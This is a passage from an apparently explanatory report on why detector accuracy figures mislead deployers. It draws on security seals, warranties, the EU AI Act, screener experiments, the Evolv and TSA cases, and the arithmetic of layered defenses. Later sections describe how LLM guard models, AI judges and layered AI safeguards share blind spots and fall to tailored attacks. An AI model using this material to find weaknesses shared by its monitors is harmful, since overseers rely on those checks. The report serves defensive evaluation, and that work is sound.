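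A later FTC case supports the charge of lax checking. The FTC (2015) alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

Users might be expected to see through a worthless seal, after which nobody would pay for it. Edelman suggested that they learn slowly, so a certifier can live for years on the reputation of its first members. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members did in January 2006. (These figures judge past members by their later conduct.)

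BBBOnLine's stricter seal had 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287, or 1%. About 7 would have been expected at the rate for uncertified sites, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Edelman credited the low rate to the program's detailed checks on applicants. Among sites with forms or downloads, however, certified sites were estimated to be more likely to be untrustworthy than uncertified ones. The study is therefore better evidence that lax certification fails than that strict certification works. Strict certification may also be too slow for a market in which detectors change every few months, since BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants.

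### Warranties

In principle, a warranty is a better signal of quality than a certificate, because a vendor loses money when its product fails, while a certifier gets its fee whether or not it is right. Suppose each vendor in the invented market promises to pay a customer $1 million if an attack gets past the detector. A customer has such an attack in 1% of years with an excellent detector, 6% with a fair one and 10% with a poor one. The warranty therefore adds an average of $10,000, $60,000 or $100,000 to the vendor's yearly cost per customer, for totals of $80,000, $105,000 and $110,000. At a price of $100,000, only the vendor of an excellent detector can offer the warranty without losing money, so buyers can trust it as a sign of quality.

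Now suppose the fine print excludes nine out of ten attacks. The promise then costs even the poor vendor only $10,000, so all three vendors can offer it, and it no longer distinguishes them.

Real warranties tend to have restrictive terms. In *Cyber warranties*, Woods and Moore examined the terms of 15 warranties for security products. Ten only promised to repair or replace a defective product. The other five covered some consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million, and one of those paid only for ransoms. None covered regulatory fines or third parties' losses, so the people Anderson worried about, who suffer from a failure they couldn't have prevented, would get nothing.

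The exclusions could be severe. A backup provider wouldn't pay for breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A network monitoring company paid only for attacks by advanced groups, which are presumably the hardest to detect, so it would owe nothing for missing an easy one.

Woods and Moore still see some value in a warranty's fine print, because it forces vendors to state what their products can't do. A deployer comparing AI filters could read warranties for the same information. If a vendor advertises protection against prompt injection but excludes attacks that are new or written by the customer's own users, the exclusions describe the product better than the advertisement does.

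### The EU duty to declare accuracy

Governments can also require vendors to disclose how well their products work. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state the systems' accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. This requirement doesn't apply yet. In 2026 the EU amended the Act, keeping this wording but changing the start dates to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as remote biometric identification, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

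Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The European Commission must also specify where providers of AI in regulated products can skip some requirements because other EU law protects people equally well. A filter for planted instructions would probably fall under the duty only as part of a high-risk system, so many detectors that AI deployers buy won't have to meet it.

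Article 15 doesn't prescribe a metric or a test. A provider could declare 98% accuracy from a static test, and buyers would be little better off than they are now. The rule on instructions is more demanding. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions to state the accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. An attacker who rewrites a blocked message is surely foreseeable, so a provider who declared only a static result would have a weak case for compliance. It is unknown how strictly authorities will interpret this. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, which could make declared figures comparable. If Grigg is right, vendors will then build for those benchmarks, and buyers will treat a passing score as due diligence.

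Grigg preferred a duty to disclose failures. A California law requires companies to tell people when they have lost their personal information. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint had to reveal a large breach, its share price fell, and other companies disclosed breaches within a month. Grigg took this as a sign that companies had been hiding breaches. The equivalent for detectors would be a duty to report the threats they missed in real use. A vendor couldn't improve that record by choosing an easier test, but a vendor that never looked for misses would have few to report.

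## How an accuracy figure changes what deployers do

People who work with a detector may act differently once they have read its detection rate. They may check less carefully themselves. Their managers may cut other safeguards that now look unnecessary. The deployer may also increase its *exposure*, which is how much it lets depend on the system, by adding users, permissions, data or unsupervised actions. Any of these reactions can cancel out the protection that the detector adds, and if the figure was too high, they can leave the deployer worse off than before.

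### Stated accuracy and reliance

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports an experiment in which 1,994 paid US workers on Mechanical Turk predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants guessed whether one person would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the researchers gave some participants one of four figures for the model's accuracy on earlier data (60%, 70%, 90% or 95%) and gave the rest no figure.

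Before they had any feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who had read a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy had a modest effect, explaining about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

Halfway through, participants learned that the model had got 80% of the first 20 dates right. After that, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation. A second experiment split 757 people into two groups. For one group, the model got everything right in the first half, and the stated accuracy still mattered afterward. For the other, it got only 55% right, and the difference between people who had read that the model was 60% accurate and those who had read 90% was no longer significant. But in a third experiment, which compared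 stated accuracies of 50% and 90% among 1,042 people, the stated accuracy still mattered even after people had seen the model do badly.

Experience therefore corrects a misleading figure, though not always completely. But detector users seldom get feedback like that shown on the experiment's feedback screen, and most misses stay hidden. A deployer may therefore remain in the same position as participants in the first half of the experiment, when the stated figure had the most influence.

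Information about individual cases may not help much either. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) repeated the dating task and also showed participants how confident the model was in each prediction. Confidence affected whether participants believed a prediction was correct, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected both.

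Other results are mixed. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to spot deception with a model's help, and stating any accuracy figure, even 50%, made them trust the model more. Also explaining the 50% as a frequency almost eliminated the effect. But *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which also tested people on spotting deception, found that accuracy statements and guidelines did not significantly raise trust.

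These tasks were all low-stakes and mostly done by people with no relevant training. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each, gave them AI tools of different quality, and told them how good their tool was. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and accepted its recommendation more readily. Dell'Acqua reports that they were also less accurate than recruiters with the worse AI.

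Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that last result. By Collins's reading of the data, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with a tool described as 75% accurate, and 74.4% with one described as 85% accurate. The one-point difference between the two tools is very small. The significant result came from a measure based on recruiters' confidence ratings, and it only just reached significance. The descriptions also differed in wording, with the 85% tool said to have performed "very well" and the 75% tool "well". Collins thinks the drop in time and effort is more likely to replicate.

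Those figures also suggest that less checking isn't always harmful. Recruiters would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted everything the better tool recommended, so their own judgment made the results worse. Less checking does harm when the stated accuracy doesn't hold for the task, as Workado's didn't, or when people could have caught the tool's mistakes.

The form of AI assistance also affects how accurately people judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with several kinds of AI assistance. Some kinds helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so they produced no overall gain. Showing people only the evidence the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was correct, and did no harm when it was incorrect. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that AI-written explanations made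 people rely more on the AI's answers and miss more of its errors. A deployer could conclude from these results that human reviewers should see the suspicious passage before the detector's verdict on it.

### Airport screeners with an automated helper

Some airports use detectors that draw a red frame around anything in an X-ray image that might be explosive, and leave the screener to decide whether to send the bag for a search. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 professional screeners on a simulator with three versions of such a detector. Hügli's summary in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research center, gives these numbers:

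| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like current machines | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns nearly match. Screeners acted on alarms about as often as alarms were right, whatever the detection rate.

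With the 86% detector, screeners ignored about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives, which lack wires and a detonator and can look like any other lump of organic material. As a result, the detector and screener together caught fewer bare explosives than the detector would have if every alarm had led to a search. Psychologists call this tendency to ignore alarms the cry-wolf effect.

The screeners acted on correct alarms more often than false ones and cleared most of the false ones, which spared many passengers a search. At real checkpoints, according to CASRA, only 1% to 2% of images contain explosives, and nearly all of those are simulated ones used in tests. At that base rate, the 86% detector's precision would be between 4% and 8%, which would give screeners even more reason to ignore it. The researchers recommend that airports tell screeners to send every flagged bag for a search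 when precision is below 50%.

A high detection rate can lead people to trust a detector too much or too little, depending on what they see every day. A manager who has read that the detection rate is 86% may relax, while the screeners, who mostly see false alarms, may start ignoring the alerts.

A detector can also distract people from threats it wasn't built to find. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analyzed results from 99 screeners who had to find bombs, guns and knives with the help of a bomb detector. In every group, the detector caught 75% of the bombs and raised 32 false alarms, for an accuracy of 91%. The groups differed only in where the false alarms fell. They all fell on harmless bags for one group, while for the others some or all fell on the wrong part of a bag that held a gun or a knife.

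Screeners in those other groups had a miss rate for knives about eight percentage points higher. An accuracy figure would have shown no difference between the three detectors. The researchers don't attribute the extra misses to complacency, because screeners recognized many of the bad alarms and rated their trust in the detector at only about 3 out of 7. Screeners may have stopped searching the rest of the image once they had dealt with the red frame.

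### The TSA's plan for fewer screeners

The evidence on cutting other safeguards comes from cases rather than experiments. In its budget request for 2015, the TSA asked to cut 1,441 full-time screeners, and for 2016 it proposed to cut another 1,666. It justified both cuts by "risk-based security", which gives passengers the agency considers low-risk a quicker, lighter check in PreCheck lanes. The agency argued that these lanes needed fewer staff.

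Roth, the inspector general, told senators in June 2016 that the planned cuts were "far too optimistic" even under the TSA's own approach to screening. The agency gave up some of its more dangerous practices after his office's audits found unacceptable risks in that approach. In one practice, called managed inclusion, the TSA sent randomly chosen passengers through PreCheck lanes without assessing them. Other layers of security were supposed to compensate, but Roth said they were "often simply not present". By the summer of 2016, the TSA had fewer screeners, more passengers than ever, and long lines.

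Sorting passengers by risk is a form of detection, and the TSA planned its staffing as if the sorting worked. But the agency's argument was about efficiency and didn't rest on a miss rate, so the case shows how confidence in a detector can affect a deployer's decisions, not how an accuracy figure can. The long lines delayed passengers, but they aren't evidence that more weapons got through.

### Evolv and the 70% labor saving

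According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that its Express scanner would detect all weapons and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Its then chief executive, Peter George, said in 2021 that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", the BBC reported. More than 800 schools in 40 states installed the scanners. They typically cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, five times as much as metal detectors, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. One Kentucky district spent $17 million.

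The evidence behind these claims was weak. In a 2021 test at a soccer stadium in Columbus, Ohio, the scanners missed two small handguns and caught 58% of knives, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*. Evolv advertised a report by a sports-security center as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. Evolv also claimed that the British government had tested and approved its technology, but the BBC reported in 2024 that this was false.

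In October 2022, a seven-inch knife got past a school scanner in Utica, New York, and was used in a stabbing. The superintendent later told the BBC that the scanner "truly, truly does not find knives", and NBC Chicago reported that the district canceled its contract after the stabbing.

Raising the sensitivity of Evolv's scanners pushed the false-alarm rate to 50%, which undid the labor saving. Suppose 1,000 students arrive within half an hour and each search takes 30 seconds. A school needs about four people to do the searching at a false-alarm rate of 25%, and eight or nine at 50%. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to catch more knives, but said that it would still miss some, raise more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. The company also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC said in its complaint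 that this made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors.

NBC Chicago found two more stabbings at schools with the scanners, in Columbus in April 2023 and in Buffalo in 2024. Gizmodo reported that another scanner missed an off-duty police officer's gun but stopped a student for a lunchbox. These incidents show that the scanners miss weapons, but not how often. A knife found at a school may also have come in through another door.

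New York City's subway trial produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans. It didn't settle the question either, because it gave no miss rate. StateScoop reported that the Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure" because of the false alarms.

A federal court approved the settlement on December 5, 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no money. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), lets Evolv make claims about detection, false alarms and labor costs if they aren't misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. EFF, however, described the order as blocking all such claims.

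Schools that had signed up between April 2022 and June 2023 got 60 days to cancel. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after starting. The reasoning seems to be that a school with some experience of the scanner knew what it was buying. But a school would learn very little about missed weapons from a month's use unless it sent test weapons through.

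Evolv's interim chief executive, Mike Ellenbogen, replied that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology" and that the inquiry was about "past marketing language". His first claim is hard to reconcile with the allegation in the FTC's complaint that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, but the legal charge was indeed deceptive marketing.

Many customers stayed with Evolv. NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes schools and venues, including Disney and football stadiums, that reported high satisfaction and successful detections. The company added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) reported that a scanner found a student's gun at a Texas high school in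 November 2026. That was a success, and some customers may have good reasons to be satisfied, but satisfaction mostly reflects what customers can see. That same month, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that a school had switched off another company's product because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

According to the record, Evolv used the promised 70% to sell scanners, and schools that wanted better detection of knives had to expect more work. It is unclear from the record how many schools let guards go because of that promise.

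### When exposure outgrows protection

An increase in exposure can be harder to notice than a staff cut, because each step looks like ordinary use of a working product. For example, a company might give its AI agent to more employees, then let the agent send email without approval, then connect it to the customer database.

Suppose that without a detector, threats cost a deployer an amount L each year. A detector with a true miss rate m reduces this to m × L. If exposure then grows k-fold, and attacks and damage grow with it, the yearly loss becomes k × m × L. Losses are higher than they were before the detector whenever

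k × m > 1

A deployer who believes a reported miss rate of 2% will think that exposure can grow 50-fold before losses return to their old level. If the true miss rate is 50%, they return to it after a twofold growth. The table gives losses as a multiple of L:

| Growth in exposure | Losses the deployer expects (2% missed) | Actual losses (50% missed) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 2-fold | 0.04 | 1 |
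| 10-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| 50-fold | 1 | 25 |

Five times as many users, each with an agent that can reach twice as much valuable data, would be enough for tenfold growth. The deployer in the table would expect losses to fall by 80%, but they would rise fivefold.

A gap of this size between reported and true miss rates is realistic. At a 1% false-alarm rate, PIGuard missed 4.9% of attacks in one benchmark and 97.9% in another. A deployer could seemingly justify 20-fold growth using the first figure, but almost none using the second.

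The value of m should be the miss rate of the detector and the staff together. If a detector catches 86% of threats but staff act on only half of its correct alarms, 43% of threats are stopped this way, and the other 57% get through unless staff find them unaided. The safe limit on growth then falls from about sevenfold to less than twofold.

If the detector replaces an older human approval step that missed 20% of threats, losses rise when k × m exceeds 0.2. Here k is the factor by which exposure grows, and m is the detector's true miss rate. With a true miss rate of 50%, losses are two and a half times as high even if exposure doesn't grow.

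The model is crude. Attacks may grow faster than exposure, because a more valuable target attracts more attackers, or more slowly if few attackers are interested. Growth also brings benefits, so a deployer may reasonably accept higher losses, but it is dangerous to accept them unknowingly.

The TSA is a real example of growing exposure. Roth testified that from 2012 the agency "massively increased" the use of PreCheck, partly by admitting broad categories of people based on questionable assumptions about their risk. Nobody has published how this affected the number of weapons that got through.

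### Evidence from AI deployers

The evidence that a high accuracy figure changes what AI deployers do is indirect. The participants in the experiments above were crowdworkers, recruiters, fact-checkers and airport screeners, none of whom were deploying an AI system, and the TSA and Evolv cases concern physical checkpoints. The evidence is fairly good for the claim that stated accuracy affects how readily people follow a machine, weaker for the claim that organizations cut other safeguards, and weakest for the claim that exposure grows, which rests mainly on arithmetic and one agency's history.

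Researchers could test this directly by giving comparable deployers different true figures for the same detector, such as its static result or its adaptive one, and recording for a year how many reviewers each deployer kept, which permissions it granted and how many users it added. A single deployer that records its users, permissions and manual checks on the day it installs a detector can later work out its own k, though it will still need a good test to find m.

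## What several detectors in a row can stop

A deployer whose detector misses too many attacks can add other safeguards behind it. In this *layered defense*, an attack must pass several safeguards to succeed. An AI company might screen each request, train the model to refuse harmful ones, and then screen the answer. OpenAI lists this approach among its core safety principles, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025).

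People usually argue for layers by multiplying their miss rates. If three layers each miss 5% of attacks, then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of all attacks get through, or 1 in 8,000. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives an example in which the chance of a safety failure falls to one in ten billion, on the stated assumption that the safeguards fail independently.

This calculation is only as accurate as the miss rates used in it. If three independent layers each miss 40% of attacks instead of the reported 5%, together they let through 6.4% of attacks instead of 0.0125%. Each layer's miss rate is 8 times the reported rate, so the combined miss rate is 8³, or 512, times what the reported rates imply.

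Multiplying also gives the wrong answer if the layers miss the same attacks. Suppose 20% of attacks beat all three layers, perhaps because all three developers left the same topic out of their training data. Each layer independently misses 25% of the other 80%. Each layer still misses 40% of all attacks (20% plus a quarter of 80%), but the chain now lets through 20% + 80% × 0.25³, or about 21%.

| Assumption | Each layer misses | All three miss |
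|---|---|---|
| Reported rate, independent layers | 5% | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) |
| True rate, independent layers | 40% | 6.4% |
| True rate, one shared weakness | 40% | 21% |

A weakness that defeats several layers at once is a *shared failure*. Testing each layer separately would give a 40% miss rate in both of the last two rows, so it couldn't distinguish them. The difference matters to a deployer considering buying a fourth layer. That layer would cut the share of attacks that get through from 6.4% to 2.6% if the layers were independent, but only from 21.3% to 20.3% if they shared the weakness. No number of further layers with that weakness could bring the share below 20%.

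### Swiss cheese and diesel generators

The psychologist James Reason compared layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each barrier has holes that open and close at random, and that harm follows when all the holes happen to line up. The model's emphasis on chance rather than deliberate action fits a hospital, where nobody is trying to give a patient the wrong drug, better than it fits security. An attacker looks for the place where the holes line up and can keep looking after a failure, as the adaptive tests of single defenses showed.

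Some inputs get past every detector in a row because the detectors share a weakness. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several components fail because of one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of having backups. They trace the first guideline on modeling these failures to a 1975 American reactor safety study.

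Nuclear plants keep emergency diesel generators in case they lose outside power. Buying them from different manufacturers makes a shared design fault less likely. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out that the generators will probably still share an environment and maintenance practices. Two AI models from different companies are in a similar position if they learned from much the same text.

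Engineers quantify this problem using the *beta factor*, the probability that when one component fails, the same cause also makes the others fail. In the invented chain it is one half, because 20 of the 40 percentage points that each layer misses come from the shared weakness. The nuclear industry can estimate such numbers from experience because the NRC and a national laboratory keep a database of common-cause failures. A deployer who multiplies miss rates assumes, without checking, that the beta factor is zero.

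### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately, running every version, and taking a majority vote. This method, called N-version programming, depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly.

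Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide whether radar echoes came from a threat, so it was a detector in the sense used here. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

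Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, then given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the mistakes show how this can happen without copying. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. About half of the faults turned up in two or more programs. The shared faults in the first analysis all involved both universities, so they didn't come from one university's teaching. Experience didn't prevent them either, since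 the most experienced real-time programmer's version contained several shared faults.

Proponents of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused them of inaccuracy. The original paper covers one small problem, and Knight and Leveson didn't know whether the result would extend to others. They also didn't conclude that the method is useless. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time. But few projects could pay for 27 versions, and one that bought two or three would be relying on them to fail independently, which the programs in the experiment did not do.

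### Language models that make the same mistakes

A deployer who wants a second opinion on a language model's work will often ask another language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity differently and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

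Voting doesn't necessarily help. In the tests reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to tell which one.

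Different AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall together. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

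Models fail together partly because some questions have wrong answers that are tempting to any model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still failed together more often than chance would explain. Tieman and Markou also used a compression program to find patterns shared between the models' responses to unrelated open-ended prompts. The excess in shared failures was about half as large in the pairs whose writing differed most. Comparing writing might therefore help a deployer choose a second model, although Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

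These results matter when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and every grader favored models similar to itself. One grader from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, against 67% for a larger Llama model from Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored with an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. According to Kim and colleagues, a grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. A guard model is therefore weakest on the mistakes it shares with the model it guards.

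Still, exam questions are only indirect evidence about attack detectors. A deployer needs to know how often two detectors miss the same attacks. How often they agree when both are wrong doesn't measure this, because detectors that miss an attack always give the same wrong answer, "harmless".

### Guards for AI agents

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured exactly that. The test used 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. The guards were four language models acting as judges and a filter of 174 text-matching rules. Here are two of the pairs, the first made up of two Anthropic models:

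| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rule filter and AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Both judges missed the same action nearly five times as often as we would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates. The rule filter alone was a worse detector than either judge, but pairing it with a judge worked much better than pairing the two judges. Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, because a DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the Anthropic models' misses overlapped with each other.

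For two layers that see the same items, the exact relationship, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, also use, is

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. Multiplying the miss rates is correct only when ρ is zero. For the two judges, ρ is about 0.43. If two layers had that correlation and each missed only 5% of attacks, 2.3% of attacks would get past both, nine times the 0.25% that multiplication gives. For a given correlation, multiplication underestimates the combined miss rate by a larger factor when the individual miss rates are lower.

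Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. If an action passed to a human reviewer counts as missed, each pair of judges was equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, and the rule filter with one judge was equivalent to about two. By the same formula, the three invented layers with the shared weakness are equivalent to 1.7.

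A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. An extra pack of rules cut the filter's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but any group of three judges already caught every attack that the new rules stopped.

The rule filter's good result is tentative. Yang found no correlation between the filter's misses and the judges' misses, but seven joint misses are too few to establish independence. On another research team's collection of risky commands, the overlap in misses was about halfway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. The filter also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field its rules didn't cover. The study didn't test attacks adapted to the guards, so its results don't cover an attacker who studies both the filter and the judges to find weaknesses they share.

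### Missing layers

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that every layer is in place. Roth found that the layers meant to compensate for the TSA's managed inclusion in PreCheck lanes were often absent. GAO reported in 2015 that the TSA had tested those layers one at a time and judged each effective. Even a sound test of that kind can't show whether a layer is in place at a given lane on a given day.

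Testing the whole arrangement might have found the gaps, but GAO reported in December 2014 that the TSA had not done so. The agency planned to start testing in October 2014 and expected it to take 12 to 18 months, but in 2016 GAO still described the test as planned. Roth made 17 recommendations after several audits of expedited screening, and the TSA at first rejected most of them. By June 2016 it had accepted more and stopped one form of managed inclusion. A year later, GAO found that the agency still had no tool for weighing trade-offs across all its security measures. Officials said it was hard to assess a system that kept changing.

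Many more attacks get through a series of layers when one of them is not always running. If three independent layers each miss 5% of the attacks they check, 1 attack in 8,000 gets through all three. If the third layer runs only half of the time, that rises to about 1 in 760.

In AI systems, the missing layer may be a human reviewer. One of the four judges in Yang's test referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a reviewer instead of blocking them. Its miss rate is 1.4%, the lowest of the four, if the reviewer stops all 47, but 9.8% if there is no reviewer and the actions go ahead. A vendor that counts every referral as a catch is crediting its product with the work of a reviewer the customer has to supply.

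### Relaxed layers

With managed inclusion, the TSA also relaxed its risk assessment because it trusted the other layers. Supporters of N-version programming reasoned similarly. Knight and Leveson cite arguments that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting among the versions would catch the errors. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

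Suppose a chain has three independent layers, each run by a different team and each missing 5% of attacks, so that 1 attack in 8,000 gets through. One team doubles its miss rate to 10% to reduce complaints, and calculates that the chain will still let through only 1 attack in 4,000. If the other two teams reason the same way, 1 attack in 1,000 gets through, which is eight times as many as before, even though each team's decision was defensible.

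Adding layers increases false alarms, which gives deployers a good reason to raise each layer's threshold. If any layer can block a request, three layers that each flag 5% of harmless requests will together flag about 14%, assuming independent false alarms. The invented detector in the threshold table near the beginning missed 20% of threats and flagged 5% of harmless items at the middle threshold, and missed 50% and flagged 1% at the high threshold. Three different detectors that each performed like that one at the high threshold would together miss 12.5% of threats and flag 3% of harmless items, if they erred independently. Both rates are lower than the single detector's at the middle threshold.

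This supports layering detectors even when none of them is excellent, but it depends on them missing different threats. If more than about 13.5% of threats evade all three detectors for a shared reason, the relaxed chain misses more than the single stricter detector would.

### Measuring the whole chain

A second layer helps whenever it catches something the first lets through, even if their failures are correlated. The rule filter shows that a fairly crude layer can do this well if it works differently from the rest. But a deployer can't tell how much a layer adds from its score when tested alone or from who made it.

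Alotaibi and Ahmed compared predictions for a chain with the chain's actual performance. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older and weakly protected open model, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. They attacked the safeguards separately and then all together, and ran everything three times. One safeguard, a separate AI model that screens requests and answers, did nearly all the work. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time against it alone and 2% against all seven, a difference that chance could explain. The team therefore also tested the other six without it:

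| Six safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safeguards at all | 74% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| Prediction from multiplying the six separate rates | 14% |
| Prediction from requests that fell to all six separate attacks | 47% |
| Whole chain, attacked directly | 57% |

Multiplying the separate rates is especially inaccurate here because each rate already reflects the model's own refusals, which are therefore counted six times. The 47% prediction allows for overlap between the safeguards but was still too low. One likely reason is that these attacks succeed partly by chance. The prediction excluded any request for which one of the six separate attacks happened to fail, even if an attack on the chain would have worked.

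The predictions also underestimated false alarms. Based on the separate tests, the seven safeguards should have refused 60 of 100 harmless requests. Together they refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some safeguards change the request or the model's instructions before passing them on, so the later ones received different inputs than when they were tested alone.

Most of the six detectors were very weak, and five made no clear difference to attack success when used alone. The figures therefore can't be used to predict how a commercial system would perform. They suggest that a deployer should send attacks through the assembled chain, with its deployment settings, and count how many get through. Harmless requests should go through the same chain.

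Such a test is more informative if every layer records a verdict on every item, including items that an earlier layer has already blocked, because the deployer can then see which layers miss the same attacks. Removing one layer at a time shows what each contributes, and would have exposed the extra rules that added nothing. The records should also show that every layer ran. The attacks need to be tailored to the chain too. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group FAR.AI, reports that standard attacks on a layered AI safeguard succeeded 0% of the time, while a tailored attack succeeded 71% of the time.

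Even a well-designed test needs a great many attacks to confirm a figure like 1 in 8,000. If none of 300 independent attacks gets through, a deployer can be 95% confident that the chain misses no more than about 1% of attacks of that kind. Showing that it misses no more than 1 in 8,000 would take about 24,000 attacks with no successes. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA about programs that must almost never fail. They argued that experiments can't establish that separately written versions of a program fail independently at such low rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to assume it.

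## Designing an independent adversarial audit

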